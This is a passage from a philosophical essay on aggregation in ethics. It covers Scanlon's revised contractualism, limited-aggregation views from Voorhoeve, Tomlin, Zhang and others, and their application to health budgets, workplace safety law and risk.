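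In *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, Otsuka (2000) objects that the additional person tips the balance only together with her companion. Scanlon now accepts the substance of this objection. He grants that the complaint about making no difference gives neither of the two a further personal reason to reject the principle. He now thinks the complaint points to a fault in how he was comparing reasons.

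Even if the tie-breaking argument succeeds, it does not settle cases where the losses differ. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, considers a choice between saving one person's life and saving many people from permanent paraplegia. If enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death, several of them must be able to tie with it, and then it is unclear why headaches could not do so too. Scanlon suggested in his book that numbers matter only when the smaller harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. Zhang objects that Scanlon did not explain this relation or show that it was consistent with the restriction to individuals' reasons. In 2002 Scanlon wrote that the book's discussion of aggregation had seemed to him its least satisfactory part.

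Parfit argued that one-by-one comparison can also reach a good answer for a bad reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two of his cases. In the first, Blue faces 100 days of pain and many others face 10 days each, and we can relieve either Blue or the others. Most people would help Blue, as the restriction requires. In the second, everybody faces 100 days, and we can either spare Blue all of hers or spare everybody, including Blue, 10 days. Blue still stands to gain far more than anyone else, so under the restriction we should help her alone, which Parfit thinks is clearly false. He concludes that Blue had the better claim in the first case because she was so much worse off than the others, not because she had more to gain.

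Otsuka's *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number* contains a more damaging case, which suggests that one-by-one comparison cannot always give an answer. A disease has paralysed all the limbs of four people, and you have three pills. For each of three patients, one pill restores both arms and further pills do nothing. For the fourth, the first pill restores one arm, the second the other arm, and the third a leg. Suppose you first plan to give all the pills to the fourth patient.

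1. Moving his third pill to one of the others costs him a leg and gives her two arms, so you should move it.
2. Moving his second pill costs him an arm and gives another patient two arms, so you should move that as well.
3. The same goes for his first pill, and now each of the three has both arms and he has nothing.
4. Compare this result with the original plan. He has lost three limbs by the change, and nobody else has gained more than two. By one-by-one comparison, you should go back to the original plan.

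Otsuka directs this objection against anyone who compares claims one by one and refuses to combine them, and he says it threatens Scanlon's position too. Giving up the comparisons would avoid the cycle, but then it would be permissible to save one person's arm rather than another's life, as Taurek thought.

### What Scanlon now says about numbers

In his book, Scanlon treated the lifeguard case as one where contractualism failed to match a strong intuition. He now thinks he underestimated the problem. Contractualism requires a principle to be justifiable in light of everyone's reasons. A rescuer who compares only the strongest reason on each side ignores everyone else's reasons, so a principle permitting her to do so fails the theory's own test. He says it was a mistake to rule out all adding across people by comparing their reasons one by one, which he calls the "strictly bilateral" interpretation.

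He keeps the requirement that an act is wrong only if some individual has a sufficient personal reason to reject any principle permitting it, but he changes how that individual assesses the opposing reasons. He starts from the idea that one person's reasons can add up. A father deciding whether to stay at work and revise a paper may have two reasons to go home, because his wife wants help with a project and his daughter wants him to listen to her music practice. Each might be too weak alone to get him to leave, but together they may be enough.

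Suppose now that Ann is on one rock and Bob and Carol are on another. Scanlon first asks whether Ann could reasonably reject a principle that allows the lifeguard to leave her and save the other two.

1. Ann has a strong personal reason to reject it, since she will drown.
2. The test requires her to take everyone's reasons into account. Bob's wish to live and Carol's are therefore both reasons for Ann not to reject the principle, and they add up as the father's reasons do.
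3. Bob's reason is equivalent to hers, so the two counterbalance each other. A counterbalanced reason is still a reason, but it no longer decides the matter.
4. Nothing counterbalances Carol's reason, so Ann cannot reasonably reject the principle.

This shows only that the lifeguard may save the two. To show that she must save the larger group, Scanlon has to find someone in it who could reject a principle permitting her to save the smaller one. He says he had seen this problem earlier but had not known how to solve it. He considers a case with W, X, Y and Z on one rock and A, B and C on the other. W wants to reject the principle that would let her drown. All the reasons against rejecting a principle count together, so those of A, B and C add up against her. But her reasons for rejecting it must be personal to her, so she cannot add those of X, Y and Z. W therefore seems to be outnumbered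 three to one, even though she belongs to the larger group.

Scanlon's solution is to consider everything that follows if W rejects the principle. A, B and C will die, but X, Y and Z will live. The reasons of X, Y and Z counterbalance those of A, B and C, without strengthening W's own objection. That leaves nothing to weigh against W's own reason to live, so she can reasonably reject the principle. The same is true of X, Y and Z, so Scanlon's answer to Anscombe's question is that a lifeguard who saves the smaller group wrongs each of the four.

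This argument works for groups of any size, which the tie-break did not obviously do. It also explains why leaving a larger group behind is a greater wrong, since more people are wronged. But Otsuka could renew his complaint, because W's objection still succeeds only if X, Y and Z are there. Scanlon's defence is that the combining happens among the considerations that one person weighs, where it should be uncontroversial. This is convincing for Ann, who faces two opposing reasons, but less so for W. W's case depends on setting the lives of X, Y and Z against those of A, B and C before considering her own, which looks much like counting the people on each side.

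The asymmetry between the two kinds of reason may also make little difference to what anyone should do. Suppose, to invent a figure, that ten cases of paraplegia counterbalance one death, and that a rescuer can prevent either one death or twelve cases of paraplegia. The twelve people cannot pool their objections, but any one of them can point out that the other eleven cases more than counterbalance the death, so her own objection still stands. Enough lesser harms can therefore prevail over a greater one, even though each person objects only as an individual. The revision also offers a way out of Otsuka's cycle. If three people each losing two limbs together count for more than one person losing three, the pills should stay with the three patients.

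### Which reasons count

The figure of ten is invented, and Scanlon does not supply one. His argument about the lifeguard applies only where everybody stands to lose the same thing. To extend it to deaths and paraplegias, he would need to say how many paraplegias counterbalance one death in a given context. Scanlon admits that he knows of no satisfactory general account of when many lesser burdens morally outweigh a few greater ones. He points out that other theories face the same question, and that his own needs less precision than utilitarianism, which requires a common scale for everybody's happiness. He needs only to know whether a particular reason is sufficient against a particular set of opposing reasons. Still, he worries that the answers may be moral judgments that contractualism cannot explain.

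If lesser reasons can add up, the hundred million viewers' reasons might again outweigh Jones's. Scanlon now says that reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision, and that relevance depends on what the decision is and the relationships between the people involved, as well as on how the harms compare in seriousness. The father's two reasons for going home, for example, have their force partly because they concern his own family.

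His new reading of Transmitter Room relies on this. A viewer has more at stake than fifteen minutes of pleasure, because the television company has led people to expect an uninterrupted match. Some will have planned their evening around it, and cable subscribers may have paid for it. So the company owes them something, and the question is whether Jones's pain is a sufficient reason to break an assurance. Scanlon compares this to a promise that someone can keep only by leaving a third person in serious need. Assurances would be meaningless if people could break them whenever somebody else would benefit slightly more, but a person in desperate need could reasonably reject a principle that never allowed exceptions. He thinks relieving Jones is clearly a sufficient reason. The company's obligation to show the match without interruption therefore lapses, leaving no reasons of that kind to add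 up.

This explains why the size of the audience matters in other cases. If the company has to shut down the transmitter for routine maintenance, it still has obligations to viewers, so it should choose a time when few people are watching. Scanlon then removes the assurance from the case, so the viewers are just strangers who would enjoy the match. He argues that if even a broken assurance does not count against rescuing Jones, neither does a stranger's momentary enjoyment.

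The comparison with promises makes the verdict easier to understand than a bare claim that small pleasures do not count. But it is incomplete, because Scanlon decides that Jones's pain cancels the company's obligation before he considers how many people the company has obligations to. A defender of totals might agree that the pain justifies disappointing one viewer, or a thousand, and still ask why the number could never matter. To answer, Scanlon has to say that each viewer's reason is ruled out separately, which is again a judgment about relevance.

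Scanlon says he has no general account of when a consideration is relevant, and that relevance is, broadly speaking, a moral question about the consideration people owe one another. His theory is circular if it has to assume answers to the moral questions it was meant to settle. He denies that this happens in Transmitter Room, where he thinks contractualist reasoning about assurances supplies the answer, but he concedes that such reasoning may not supply one in general. He also concedes that his theory explains less because relevance is a moral question. Later philosophers have offered fuller accounts of relevance.

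### Choosing for oneself and choosing for everyone

The viewers' assurance is an example of what Scanlon, following Mill, calls security. We want other people not to harm us or enter our homes, and we also want justified confidence that they won't. Only principles that others generally accept can give us that confidence, which is why Scanlon tests principles rather than single acts. Nozick had based part of his case for rights on fear, which made it hard to say what was wrong with a danger that nobody knew about. Scanlon's appeal to justified confidence avoids this problem, since workers who feel safe only because their employer has hidden a danger don't have justified confidence.

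Scanlon uses security to answer another objection of Parfit's. Grey could give White one of his organs, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. White has more to lose, so contractualism seems to require the gift, although most people would call it admirable but not obligatory. Scanlon replies that Parfit looks only at the effects of one donation. A principle applies to everyone, and anyone might be in Grey's position or in White's. If people must hand over an organ whenever somebody else would benefit more, White cannot rely on keeping his new one, since a third person may benefit more still. The principle therefore offers White less than it seems to, and Scanlon thinks White does not have sufficient reason to insist on it. A duty to pull a drowning person out of a pond does not defeat its own purpose in this way and places only a small burden on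 the rescuer, so contractualism can still require it.

Since each person is a possible donor and a possible recipient, it might seem that she could settle the matter by asking what would be best for herself. Scanlon had reason to hope so, because a prudent choice within one life would not be a moral judgment, and the charge of circularity would lose some of its force. But he concludes that these two questions can have different answers:

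- Thinking only of herself, does a person have sufficient reason to give up the right to keep her organs in exchange for the right to demand one?
- Is that reason also sufficient to reject a principle that lets *other* people keep theirs?

Suppose one person would give up secure possession of her organs for a chance of extra years, her neighbour would rather keep what he has, and both choices are reasonable. Her preference justifies her own choice but not a principle for everyone, because such a principle would deny her neighbour an option he has good reason to prefer. Anyone choosing a principle for everyone must therefore consider each person's reason to decide for herself, as well as what each person has reason to want. The reason to decide for oneself matters only when more than one choice is reasonable, so it would not matter if nobody had sufficient reason to keep an organ in such circumstances.

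This weakens the step that Harsanyi's chooser takes from her own preference among gambles to a moral ranking for the whole society. On Scanlon's reasoning, others may sensibly refuse a gamble that she could sensibly accept for herself. This is no problem for the product's defender in SPREAD, because each user decides whether to buy. But suppose that the product's fumes expose everyone in a town to the same risk, and that the company pays each resident $100. One resident may gladly accept and another may prefer clean air, and the first has no right to accept for the second.

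Some choices, however, cannot be left to individuals. The factory either runs or closes, and if it closes, the resident who wanted the money loses an option she had good reason to prefer. Her reason to decide for herself then offsets her neighbour's, so we must again compare what each of them stands to gain or lose. Scanlon's point is strongest against schemes that impose a gamble on people who could have chosen separately.

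Scanlon also worries that his explanation is less certain than what it explains. It seems clear that Grey may keep his organ, but much less clear how reasons for secure possession compare with reasons for being able to demand help. He replies that calling Grey's right a basic moral fact would not explain to White why he should accept it.

### The forty named people

In NAMED, forty identified people are certain to die so that each of ten million users can gain $100 a year. Scanlon's 1998 test is easy to apply here. Any of the forty can object that she would die under a principle permitting the product, while the strongest objection to banning it is that somebody would lose $100 a year. She can therefore reasonably reject the principle, and this would still be true if there were ten billion users or only one victim.

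On the revised view, the users' reasons are no longer excluded at the start. Each is a possible reason for a named victim not to reject the principle, and ten million of them might add up. They do so only if a stranger's $100 is relevant to a decision about her life. Scanlon gives no rule for deciding this, but his judgment about the match strongly suggests that it is not relevant. If the enjoyment of a hundred million people does not count against an hour of Jones's pain, savings of $100 can hardly count against a death. Having promised the users their product would not help the company, since the forty deaths are an even better reason to disappoint them than Jones's pain was. The victims can still reject the principle, but their case now rests on a judgment about relevance that a defender of net benefits will not share.

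Scanlon tests principles rather than single products, which gives the defender another argument. Small effects on one person add up over a life, as Scanlon accepts when he discusses pollution, where many acts that each shorten a person's life by a minute on average can together do serious harm. Benefits add up too. A principle that allowed a hundred products like NAMED would give each user $10,000 a year, which is not trivial, but the products would also kill 4,000 named people a year. Comparing people one by one still favours any of the 4,000, because a life matters more than $10,000 a year. On the revised view the answer is less secure, since a gain that size may be relevant for someone poor enough to need it for food or medicine.

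The revision makes more difference where the users' gains are serious. If the product spared some users from paraplegia, strict one-by-one comparison would still forbid it, however many were spared. Scanlon would now count them, and a large enough number might counterbalance forty deaths if rescuing people were the only issue. But the company would be killing the forty, and people have especially strong reasons to want security against being killed. In his book Scanlon had already suggested that the value of saving others may not justify killing someone. The users could also object to a principle that let companies kill identified people whenever enough others would benefit, since any user might be among the next people identified.

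## Limited aggregation: when many smaller claims may count

Scanlon now accepts that many people's reasons can add up if they are relevant to the decision, but he has no general account of relevance. Other philosophers, who defend limited aggregation, have tried to provide one. On their view, many smaller claims can together outweigh a greater one, but only if each is serious enough to be relevant to it. Most of them think preventing enough cases of paralysis can take priority over preventing one death, but preventing sore throats cannot, however many there are.

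The sore throats come from an example of Frances Kamm's, in which a rescuer can save A's life, or save B's life and also cure C's sore throat. In the case of the two sinking boats, Kamm argued that a third person in danger of drowning breaks the tie between the other two. She thinks a third person with a sore throat does not break it, so A should keep an equal chance of rescue.

Suppose a rescuer can either save A or save another person and cure a sore throat as well. In *How to Count Sore Throats*, Bourguignon and Mossé point out that if the sore throat decides the matter, A loses the 50% chance of living that a coin toss would give her. On their explanation, no number of sore throats can outweigh that chance. The explanation also helps with harms of intermediate severity. Kamm thinks that paralysis in one leg can break a tie between two deaths, although no number of such paralyses outweighs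 a death. Both judgments can be right if a paralysed leg is serious enough to weigh against a 50% chance of living but not against a whole life.

The explanation is harder to accept when more people are in danger. If a rescuer can save only one of several billion people, a fair lottery gives each of them almost no chance. A sore throat might then be enough to decide who lives, unless a person's claim to a fair chance stays strong however small the chance is. Bourguignon and Mossé suggest that the answer may depend on how we should treat risk more generally.

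### What a person may refuse to give up

Kamm ignores very small losses because of what individuals owe each other. She holds that if you are otherwise fine, you have a duty to put up with a sore throat to save a stranger's life, and that losses each person has a duty to bear cannot add up to outweigh that life.

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve built a full theory on a similar idea. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, calls it Aggregate Relevant Claims. It has five parts:

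1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim.
2. Claims compete if the rescuer cannot satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more its holder stands to gain, and the worse off she would be without help.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
5. The rescuer should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, each weighted by its strength.

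Voorhoeve's view depends mostly on its fourth part, which requires a test for when a claim is strong enough to be relevant. He asks us to take each person's place in turn and suppose that she alone must choose between her own claim and the strongest competing claim, held by a stranger. She may care about herself as much as morality permits and about the stranger as little as it permits. If she could still permissibly put herself first, her claim is relevant. A man who can either prevent his own paraplegia or cure a stranger's fatal illness may prevent his paraplegia, so paraplegia is relevant to death. He may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches are not relevant to death.

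Taurek also reasoned from what a person may do for himself to what a rescuer may do, and Parfit objected that a rescuer has no such stake. Voorhoeve's use of the idea is more modest. His rescuer considers what each person may do for himself to find out whether people disagree, without claiming the same permission to be partial. If even the headache sufferers, at their most self-interested, would have to put the dying person first, then saving him is justified from everybody's point of view. If the others face paraplegia instead, both sides may put themselves first. Comparing claims one by one from each person's point of view then does not settle the conflict, so Voorhoeve settles it by adding up the claims.

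Kamm draws the line in a different place. Voorhoeve, in *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do*, notes that she suggests nobody has a duty to give up an arm for a stranger's life, and wonders whether arms might therefore add up against a life. Elsewhere she denies that even 10,000 cases of paraplegia outweigh one death. Voorhoeve finds it absurd that a national health service should follow her on this, and that seems right.

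Some evidence suggests that limited aggregation matches what people think. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list. It asked whether a large enough number of paraplegias should take priority over a young adult's life, and whether a large enough number of day-long mild headaches should.

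| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Enough paraplegias, but no number of headaches | 63.9% |
| No number of either | 31.2% |
| Enough of either | 4.1% |
| Enough headaches, but no number of paraplegias | 0.8% |

Few people in this group therefore supported Norcross's chain from a death to many headaches. Voorhoeve warns that the sample is not representative even of philosophers, since people who already cared about the question were probably more likely to answer.

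John Halstead objects in *The Numbers Always Count* (2016) that there are countless possible compromises between adding up claims and not adding them up, and that choosing one because it gives the verdicts we want is ad hoc. He adds that Voorhoeve's test assumes what it should prove. A headache sufferer must put a stranger's life before her own headache, but this shows nothing about a million headaches unless we already think that claims should be compared one by one. Voorhoeve replies that he takes the appeal of one-by-one comparison for granted, and that his test is meant to show which departures from it are serious. The reply is fair, but the test, so understood, will not persuade someone like Norcross, who gives one-by-one comparison no authority.

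Zhang raises a different objection. Suppose A has solemnly promised to save B's life even if A must lose both arms to do it. A may no longer save her arms instead, so the test seems to imply that losing them is irrelevant to anyone else's choice, which is absurd. Voorhoeve can reply that the test concerns strangers, and that he lets people favour themselves only when no rights or special relationships forbid it. We should then ask what A would have been permitted to do without the promise.

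Zhang's own explanation does not use Voorhoeve's test. Suppose a stamp collector could buy a rare stamp if his uncle died and left him money. The stamp seems to give him no reason at all to hasten the death, rather than a weak reason that stronger ones outweigh. In Zhang's view, the value of a life likewise cancels a headache's force as a reason when the two conflict. This describes the judgment well but doesn't specify which harms lose their force in this way, whereas Voorhoeve's test at least offers a way to find out.

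### Three sizes of claim

Mann's *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices* (2022) describes a rescuer who can prevent one death, 100 serious injuries or 1,000,000 headaches. Serious injuries are relevant to death and headaches to serious injuries, but headaches are not relevant to death. Suppose that a headache counts for 1, a serious injury for 900 and a death for 80,000. These weights are invented, but they fit Mann's assumptions that 100 serious injuries outweigh a death and that 1,000 headaches outweigh a serious injury.

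| Choice | Totals of relevant claims | What the rescuer should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injuries | 80,000 against 90,000 | The injuries |
| Injuries or headaches | 90,000 against 1,000,000 | The headaches |
| Death or headaches | 80,000 against 0 | The death |
| All three | 80,000, 90,000 and 0 | The injuries |

The options form a cycle when compared two at a time. Voorhoeve's theory still gives an answer when all three are available, because the death makes the headaches irrelevant and the injuries then have the larger total. A rescuer following the theory who could prevent either the injuries or the headaches would prevent the headaches. If she then learned that she could save a dying person instead, she would switch to preventing the injuries and let that person die. This is odd, because it gives her a reason to find out whether she could save someone she is not going to save.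 Norcross, Parfit and Halstead all press this objection.

Voorhoeve answers with an example from ordinary morality. The government asks people with a spare room to take in an asylum seeker, and you may decline because you would rather live alone. Then an old acquaintance whom you once promised to put up asks to stay. You may not break the promise just to keep your privacy, but you may break it to house the asylum seeker. The acquaintance's request can therefore rightly lead you to house the asylum seeker, even though you turn the acquaintance down, and you'd have reason to check whether he had asked. In the same way, Voorhoeve thinks it would be disrespectful to let someone die to prevent headaches, but not to prevent serious injuries.

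The example shows that an option nobody takes can matter. But Mann rejects the idea that a claim is either relevant or irrelevant to the choice as a whole. On her account, satisfying a claim is a reason to choose one option over a particular alternative. The headaches therefore still count against the injuries when a life is at stake. Each option then loses to another, so the rescuer needs a further rule for choosing among them.

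A circle of this kind is less damaging than the one Norcross pointed out, provided the view is only about what to do. Zhang accepts that enough headaches may be worse in total than a death, but denies that the total determines whom to save. "Worse than" therefore remains transitive and Norcross's chain still holds, but it no longer follows from the chain that a rescuer should leave the one to die.

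### Adding people to one side

Voorhoeve's fourth part is clear as long as everyone on the same side faces the same harm. *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin 2017) considers groups whose members face different harms. In Tomlin's cases, severe impairment is relevant to death and mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment, but mild impairment is not relevant to death. Ten severe impairments outweigh one death, and ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment.

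Suppose a rescuer can save either one dying person or ten people facing severe impairment, and the ten narrowly win. Then one person facing mild impairment joins the dying person, and a billion people facing mild impairment join the ten. The one newcomer's claim counts because the worst harm on the other side is a severe impairment, but the billion's claims do not count because someone on the other side is dying. The newcomer's claim is enough to reverse the narrow result, so the rescuer must now save the dying person instead of the ten, even though saving the ten would also benefit a billion more people.

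The rescuer could avoid this by measuring every claim against the strongest claim anywhere in the choice, including on its own side. Tomlin objects with another case, in which a lifeboat crew is heading for 100 people who face mild impairment instead of ten who face severe impairment. The crew learns that a dying person is with the hundred and presses on with more energy, but its ethics adviser orders it to turn round. Under this rule, the death has made the hundred mild impairments irrelevant, and ten severe impairments outweigh one death. Without the dying person, the crew would have kept going.

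Respect for the dying person cannot justify this, because the crew was about to save her along with the rest. Tomlin was prepared to accept limited aggregation before he found these cases, and he thinks they are a more serious problem for it than the circle of three options. He concedes that the alternatives are also hard to accept. If we never add claims together, we must let a billion people become paralysed to save one life, and if we always do, enough mild headaches outweigh one life. But neither of these alternatives lets an extra person on one side count against that side.

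### Matching claims with one another

Victor Tadros proposed a way out in *Localized Restricted Aggregation* (2019). He gives up the question of whether a claim is relevant to the choice as a whole. A claim can offset any competing claim that it is relevant to, even if a much stronger claim is also at stake. Van Gils and Tomlin worked this out as a procedure, which they call sequential claims-matching:

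1. Find the strongest claim on either side.
2. If enough competing claims are relevant to it, cancel it against them, and remove the claims used to cancel it.
3. Do the same with the strongest claim that remains.
4. When nothing more cancels, choose the side with the strongest claim left.

In the lifeboat case, the ten severe impairments cancel out the death and the hundred mild impairments remain, so the crew carries on. The procedure also handles the billion newcomers. The ten severe impairments again cancel out the death, one of the billion mild impairments cancels out the single mild impairment on the other side, and the rest remain.

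This procedure fails in Kamm's case because A's life cancels B's, the sore throat is the only claim left, and the rescuer would have to leave A to die. Tomlin worried that on a view like this the rescue of hundreds of thousands of people could depend on one person's headache. Van Gils and Tomlin did not accept the procedure in the end.

The order in which claims are matched can also matter. In one of Zhang's examples, put here in Tomlin's terms, a rescuer must choose between two groups. The first has one dying person and a million people facing mild impairment, and the second has 15 people facing severe impairment and another million facing mild impairment. If the two millions cancel each other, the 15 outweigh the dying person. But if the first group's million cancel the 15 instead, the second group has only mild impairments left, which are not relevant to a death, so the rescuer must save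 the first group.

Joe Horton argues, in *Always Aggregate* (2018), that no version of limited aggregation can escape trouble. He begins with a choice between one dying person and a million people facing mild impairment. Anyone who accepts limited aggregation saves the dying person. Then 15 people facing severe impairment join each side, and two plausible lines of thought conflict:

- The same claims have joined both sides, so the rescuer should still save the side with the dying person.
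- The 15 who joined the million outweigh the dying person, and the million outweigh the 15 who joined the dying person. If these were two separate choices, the million's side would win both. It would be strange if it lost when the rescuer faced them together.

Full aggregation has no such difficulty, because the million win from the start.

Zhang sides with the million. His procedure, the Partial Primacy Account, starts from the strongest claim and asks which competing claims are relevant to it, then which claims are relevant to those, and so on. Claims that this search never reaches are excluded. The remaining claims offset one another from the weakest upwards, and the last step is to check whether anything still outweighs the strongest. When the 15 join each side in Horton's case, the search reaches the million, because their mild impairments are relevant to the severe impairments of the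 15, which are relevant to death. The million can now offset the 15 on the other side, and the 15 on their own side then outweigh the death. Zhang says that each of the million could reasonably complain if her claim did not count against a severe impairment, to which it is plainly relevant. He denies that adding equal claims to both sides should leave the verdict unchanged when the additions also alter which of the original claims count.

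The procedure gives the right answers in Tomlin's case of the billion and in Kamm's. A sore throat is not relevant to a death, and no claim of intermediate strength connects them, so the procedure does not count the sore throat. Zhang also uses fairness to decide the order of matching. If one way of pairing claims leaves out people whose claims are as strong as those it includes, the rescuer should use the way that includes them all.

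Bourguignon and Mossé show that bridges can let a single mild illness decide against saving a dying person. Suppose that one death ties with ten severe illnesses, and ten severe illnesses tie with 1,000 mild ones. A rescuer can save either one dying person or 1,001 people with mild illnesses, and then ten people with severe illnesses join each side. If the severe illnesses form a bridge, 1,000 of the mild illnesses cancel the ten severe illnesses opposite them, the other ten severe illnesses cancel the death, and the remaining mild illness breaks the tie. The dying person therefore loses an even chance of being saved. Anyone who thinks that a sore throat should not decide between two lives has reason to object to this result too. Zhang's procedure appears to have it, although he wants to keep Kamm's verdict.

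One response is to limit the role of bridges. On James Hart's view, as Bourguignon and Mossé describe it, mild illnesses can help to create a tie when severe ones are present, but they cannot break it, so the rescuer would toss a coin. Hart (2025), in *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma*, argues that Horton's dilemma is neither fatal nor really a dilemma. Horton has also argued that limited aggregation goes wrong when people make several decisions in a row. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that limited aggregation conflicts with certain principles about how choices over time should fit together, and that we have independent grounds to doubt those principles.

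Campbell Brown's *Is Close Enough Good Enough?* (2020) raises the general worry behind all these cases, which is that "close enough" is hard to turn into a rule that works for any mixture of claims, even if paralysis seems close enough to death and a headache does not. Each repair so far has fixed some cases and left others looking strange. That is a reason to doubt any particular procedure, but a weaker reason to doubt the original judgments about one life against many headaches, because Tomlin's and Horton's cases all mix harms of different sizes on the same side.

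### Public budgets

Real decisions do mix harms, however, and limited aggregation may seem too radical to guide them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that public health systems everywhere treat minor ailments with money that could save lives, and that hardly anyone protests. Voorhoeve replies that a minor ailment sometimes becomes serious, as when an untreated cold leads to a lung infection. People may also pay more into a system that treats their minor ailments, in which case the treatment doesn't reduce the money available to save lives.

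When treatments do compete for the same budget, Voorhoeve thinks the public agrees with him. In 1990, officials in Oregon ranked treatments for Medicaid, the US health programme for poor people, partly by cost-effectiveness. They put capping teeth above treating fatal appendicitis, and the public was outraged. Hausman attributes the outrage to compassion for the dying. That explanation need not count against Voorhoeve, because his test also involves imagining oneself in each person's place.

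Tomlin's objection to applying the view to budgets is harder to meet. A hospital can usually treat some patients from each group. Suppose it can save a dying patient cheaply, prevent severe impairment in a few people at great expense, and prevent mild impairment cheaply in a very large number. If the death makes mild impairment irrelevant, the hospital should save the dying patient and spend everything else on the severe cases. Yet without the dying patient it would have treated the many mild cases, and he will be saved whichever group gets the rest of the money. Limited aggregation therefore needs a rule for dividing money as well as for rescues. One such rule is to decide about the dying patient first, then allocate the remaining money without counting his claim.

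### Cotton dust and the feasible level of safety

Some safety laws protect people against serious harm without adding up the costs to everybody else. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the government to set standards for toxic substances at work so that, "to the extent feasible", no employee suffers material impairment of health. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration used the Act to limit cotton dust in textile mills. The dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung, which can leave workers unable to breathe properly. At least 35,000 current and retired mill workers, about one in twelve, were thought to have its most disabling form.

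The textile industry sued, arguing that the agency had to show a reasonable relation between the standard's costs and benefits. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to three. Justice Brennan wrote that "feasible" means capable of being done. He reasoned that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it put workers' health above every consideration except whether protecting it was achievable, so the agency did not have to weigh them again. Costs still mattered to whether the standard was feasible, and the agency had found that some marginal firms might close but that the industry as a whole would survive.

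The Court was interpreting a statute and did not say that Congress had chosen the best policy. Gregory Keating, the law professor who wrote *Pricelessness and Life*, defends the policy itself. The rival standard is cost-justified precaution, under which a company should spend on safety until the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar's worth of harm. Keating argues that this standard treats death or crippling injury as the same kind of thing as a higher price. A person who dies early or can no longer breathe loses most of what she needs to lead any life at all, whereas preventing that harm usually means slightly higher prices for others. He thinks people should therefore reduce significant risks of devastating harm as far as they can without destroying the activity that causes them.

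In an invented example, dust filters would add $5 a year to the clothing bills of 100 million people and prevent 20 deaths among mill workers.

- Cost of the filters: 100,000,000 × $5 = $500 million
- Value of the deaths prevented: 20 × $10 million = $200 million

Cost-justified precaution rules out the filters. The feasibility standard requires them if the mills can stay in business. Limited aggregation also requires them if we compare the workers who would die with buyers who would lose $5 each. But it gives a reason to stop short of precautions that would make the industry collapse, because thousands of workers would lose their livelihoods. That loss may be serious enough to be relevant to a death.

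Economists reply that the $500 million should be measured by the lives it could save elsewhere, not as many separate $5 losses. If another safety measure prevents deaths at $10 million each, the same money would save 50 people instead of 20. Lives would then be at stake on both sides, and anyone who accepts limited aggregation would have to consider the larger number. This argument is strong when an agency has a fixed sum to spend, but weaker here, because if the government rejects the filters, the buyers keep their $5 and mostly spend it on other things. Some economists add that regulation makes people poorer and that poorer people die younger, so even small costs eventually cause deaths. If so, those deaths belong in the comparison, but their number is uncertain and the argument needs evidence for each rule.

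Another reply, made by the law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner in *Against Feasibility Analysis* (2010), is that the feasibility standard is poorly justified. It ties workers' protection to what their industry can afford, so workers in a rich industry may get costly protection against a modest danger while those in a struggling one get little against a grave danger. This objection is stronger against the standard than against Keating's reason for it, because neither what each worker stands to lose nor the trivial cost to each customer depends on the employer's profits. A follower of limited aggregation could ask directly whether making the workers safer would impose a serious loss on anybody, and treat the industry's survival as only a rough guide to the answer.

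### Convenience and lives saved

Under Voorhoeve's test, the users' gains count in NAMED only if a user who had to choose could permissibly keep his $100 and let one of the forty named people die. Most people would say he could not, for the same reason he could not let a child drown to save a $100 coat. The users' gains are then irrelevant, however large the market. Scanlon's revised view supports the same conclusion but relies only on a judgment about the case, while Voorhoeve's test gives a reason for it.

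The test is less decisive for larger gains, because people disagree about how much they must give up for strangers. Many think they may refuse to give up $10,000 a year to save someone they have never met, so the combined gains from a hundred such products might be relevant. Tomlin similarly argues that in health care, a lifetime of untreated minor ailments may be relevant when weighed against a death, even if no single ailment is. He suggests applying limited aggregation to a whole policy instead of to each decision, so that a series of seemingly harmless refusals doesn't leave everyone much worse off. Because this approach lets small benefits be combined, it also gives defenders of hazardous products an incentive to argue for them as a package.

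Limited aggregation treats a hazard differently if it also saves lives, because claims to life are relevant to one another. Suppose that a product kills 40 people, prevents 30 other deaths, and gives its users $1 billion in total benefits. If each death is valued at $10 million, then on a net-benefit defence the gains are $1.3 billion and the harms are $400 million. Under limited aggregation, the 30 deaths prevented balance 30 of the deaths caused. The defence fails because only gains of $100 each remain to weigh against the other ten deaths. Even if the product prevented exactly 40 deaths, its convenience could not break the tie, just as a sore throat could not. But if it also spared 200 people from paraplegia, and if ten such cases outweigh one death, its benefits would outweigh its harms.

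Limited aggregation easily permits a vaccine that kills 40 people and prevents 400 other deaths. Its maker can justify it by citing the net number of lives saved, which Taurek's view would not allow.

All of these results assume that we know who will die. In SPREAD, someone would have to say that a small chance of death is itself relevant to a user's convenience, which is a further dispute. The results also treat the product's maker as a rescuer. Voorhoeve discusses only naturally occurring harms, where nobody has endangered the people who lose out. That limit matters little when the benefits are only convenience, because if $100 gains cannot justify leaving forty people to die, they can hardly justify killing them. But a maker whose product saves lives must still justify killing the forty, as it must on Scanlon's view.

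## Risk: judging by each person's chances or by who ends up dead

Limited aggregation protects the forty people in NAMED because each of them is certain to die. In SPREAD, each of the ten million users starts the year with a 1 in 250,000 chance of dying during it, and about forty of them will die. Whether the product wrongs any of them depends on whether we compare their chances at the start of the year or their outcomes at the end.

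Philosophers who compare claims have worked out both approaches:

- A person's ex ante claim is the harm she might suffer multiplied by her own probability of suffering it. At $10 million per death, each user in SPREAD has an ex ante claim of $40 against the product.
- An ex post claim is the harm that someone will in the end have suffered, whoever that turns out to be. Some philosophers count this harm in full however unlikely it is. Others multiply it by the probability that it happens to anybody at all.

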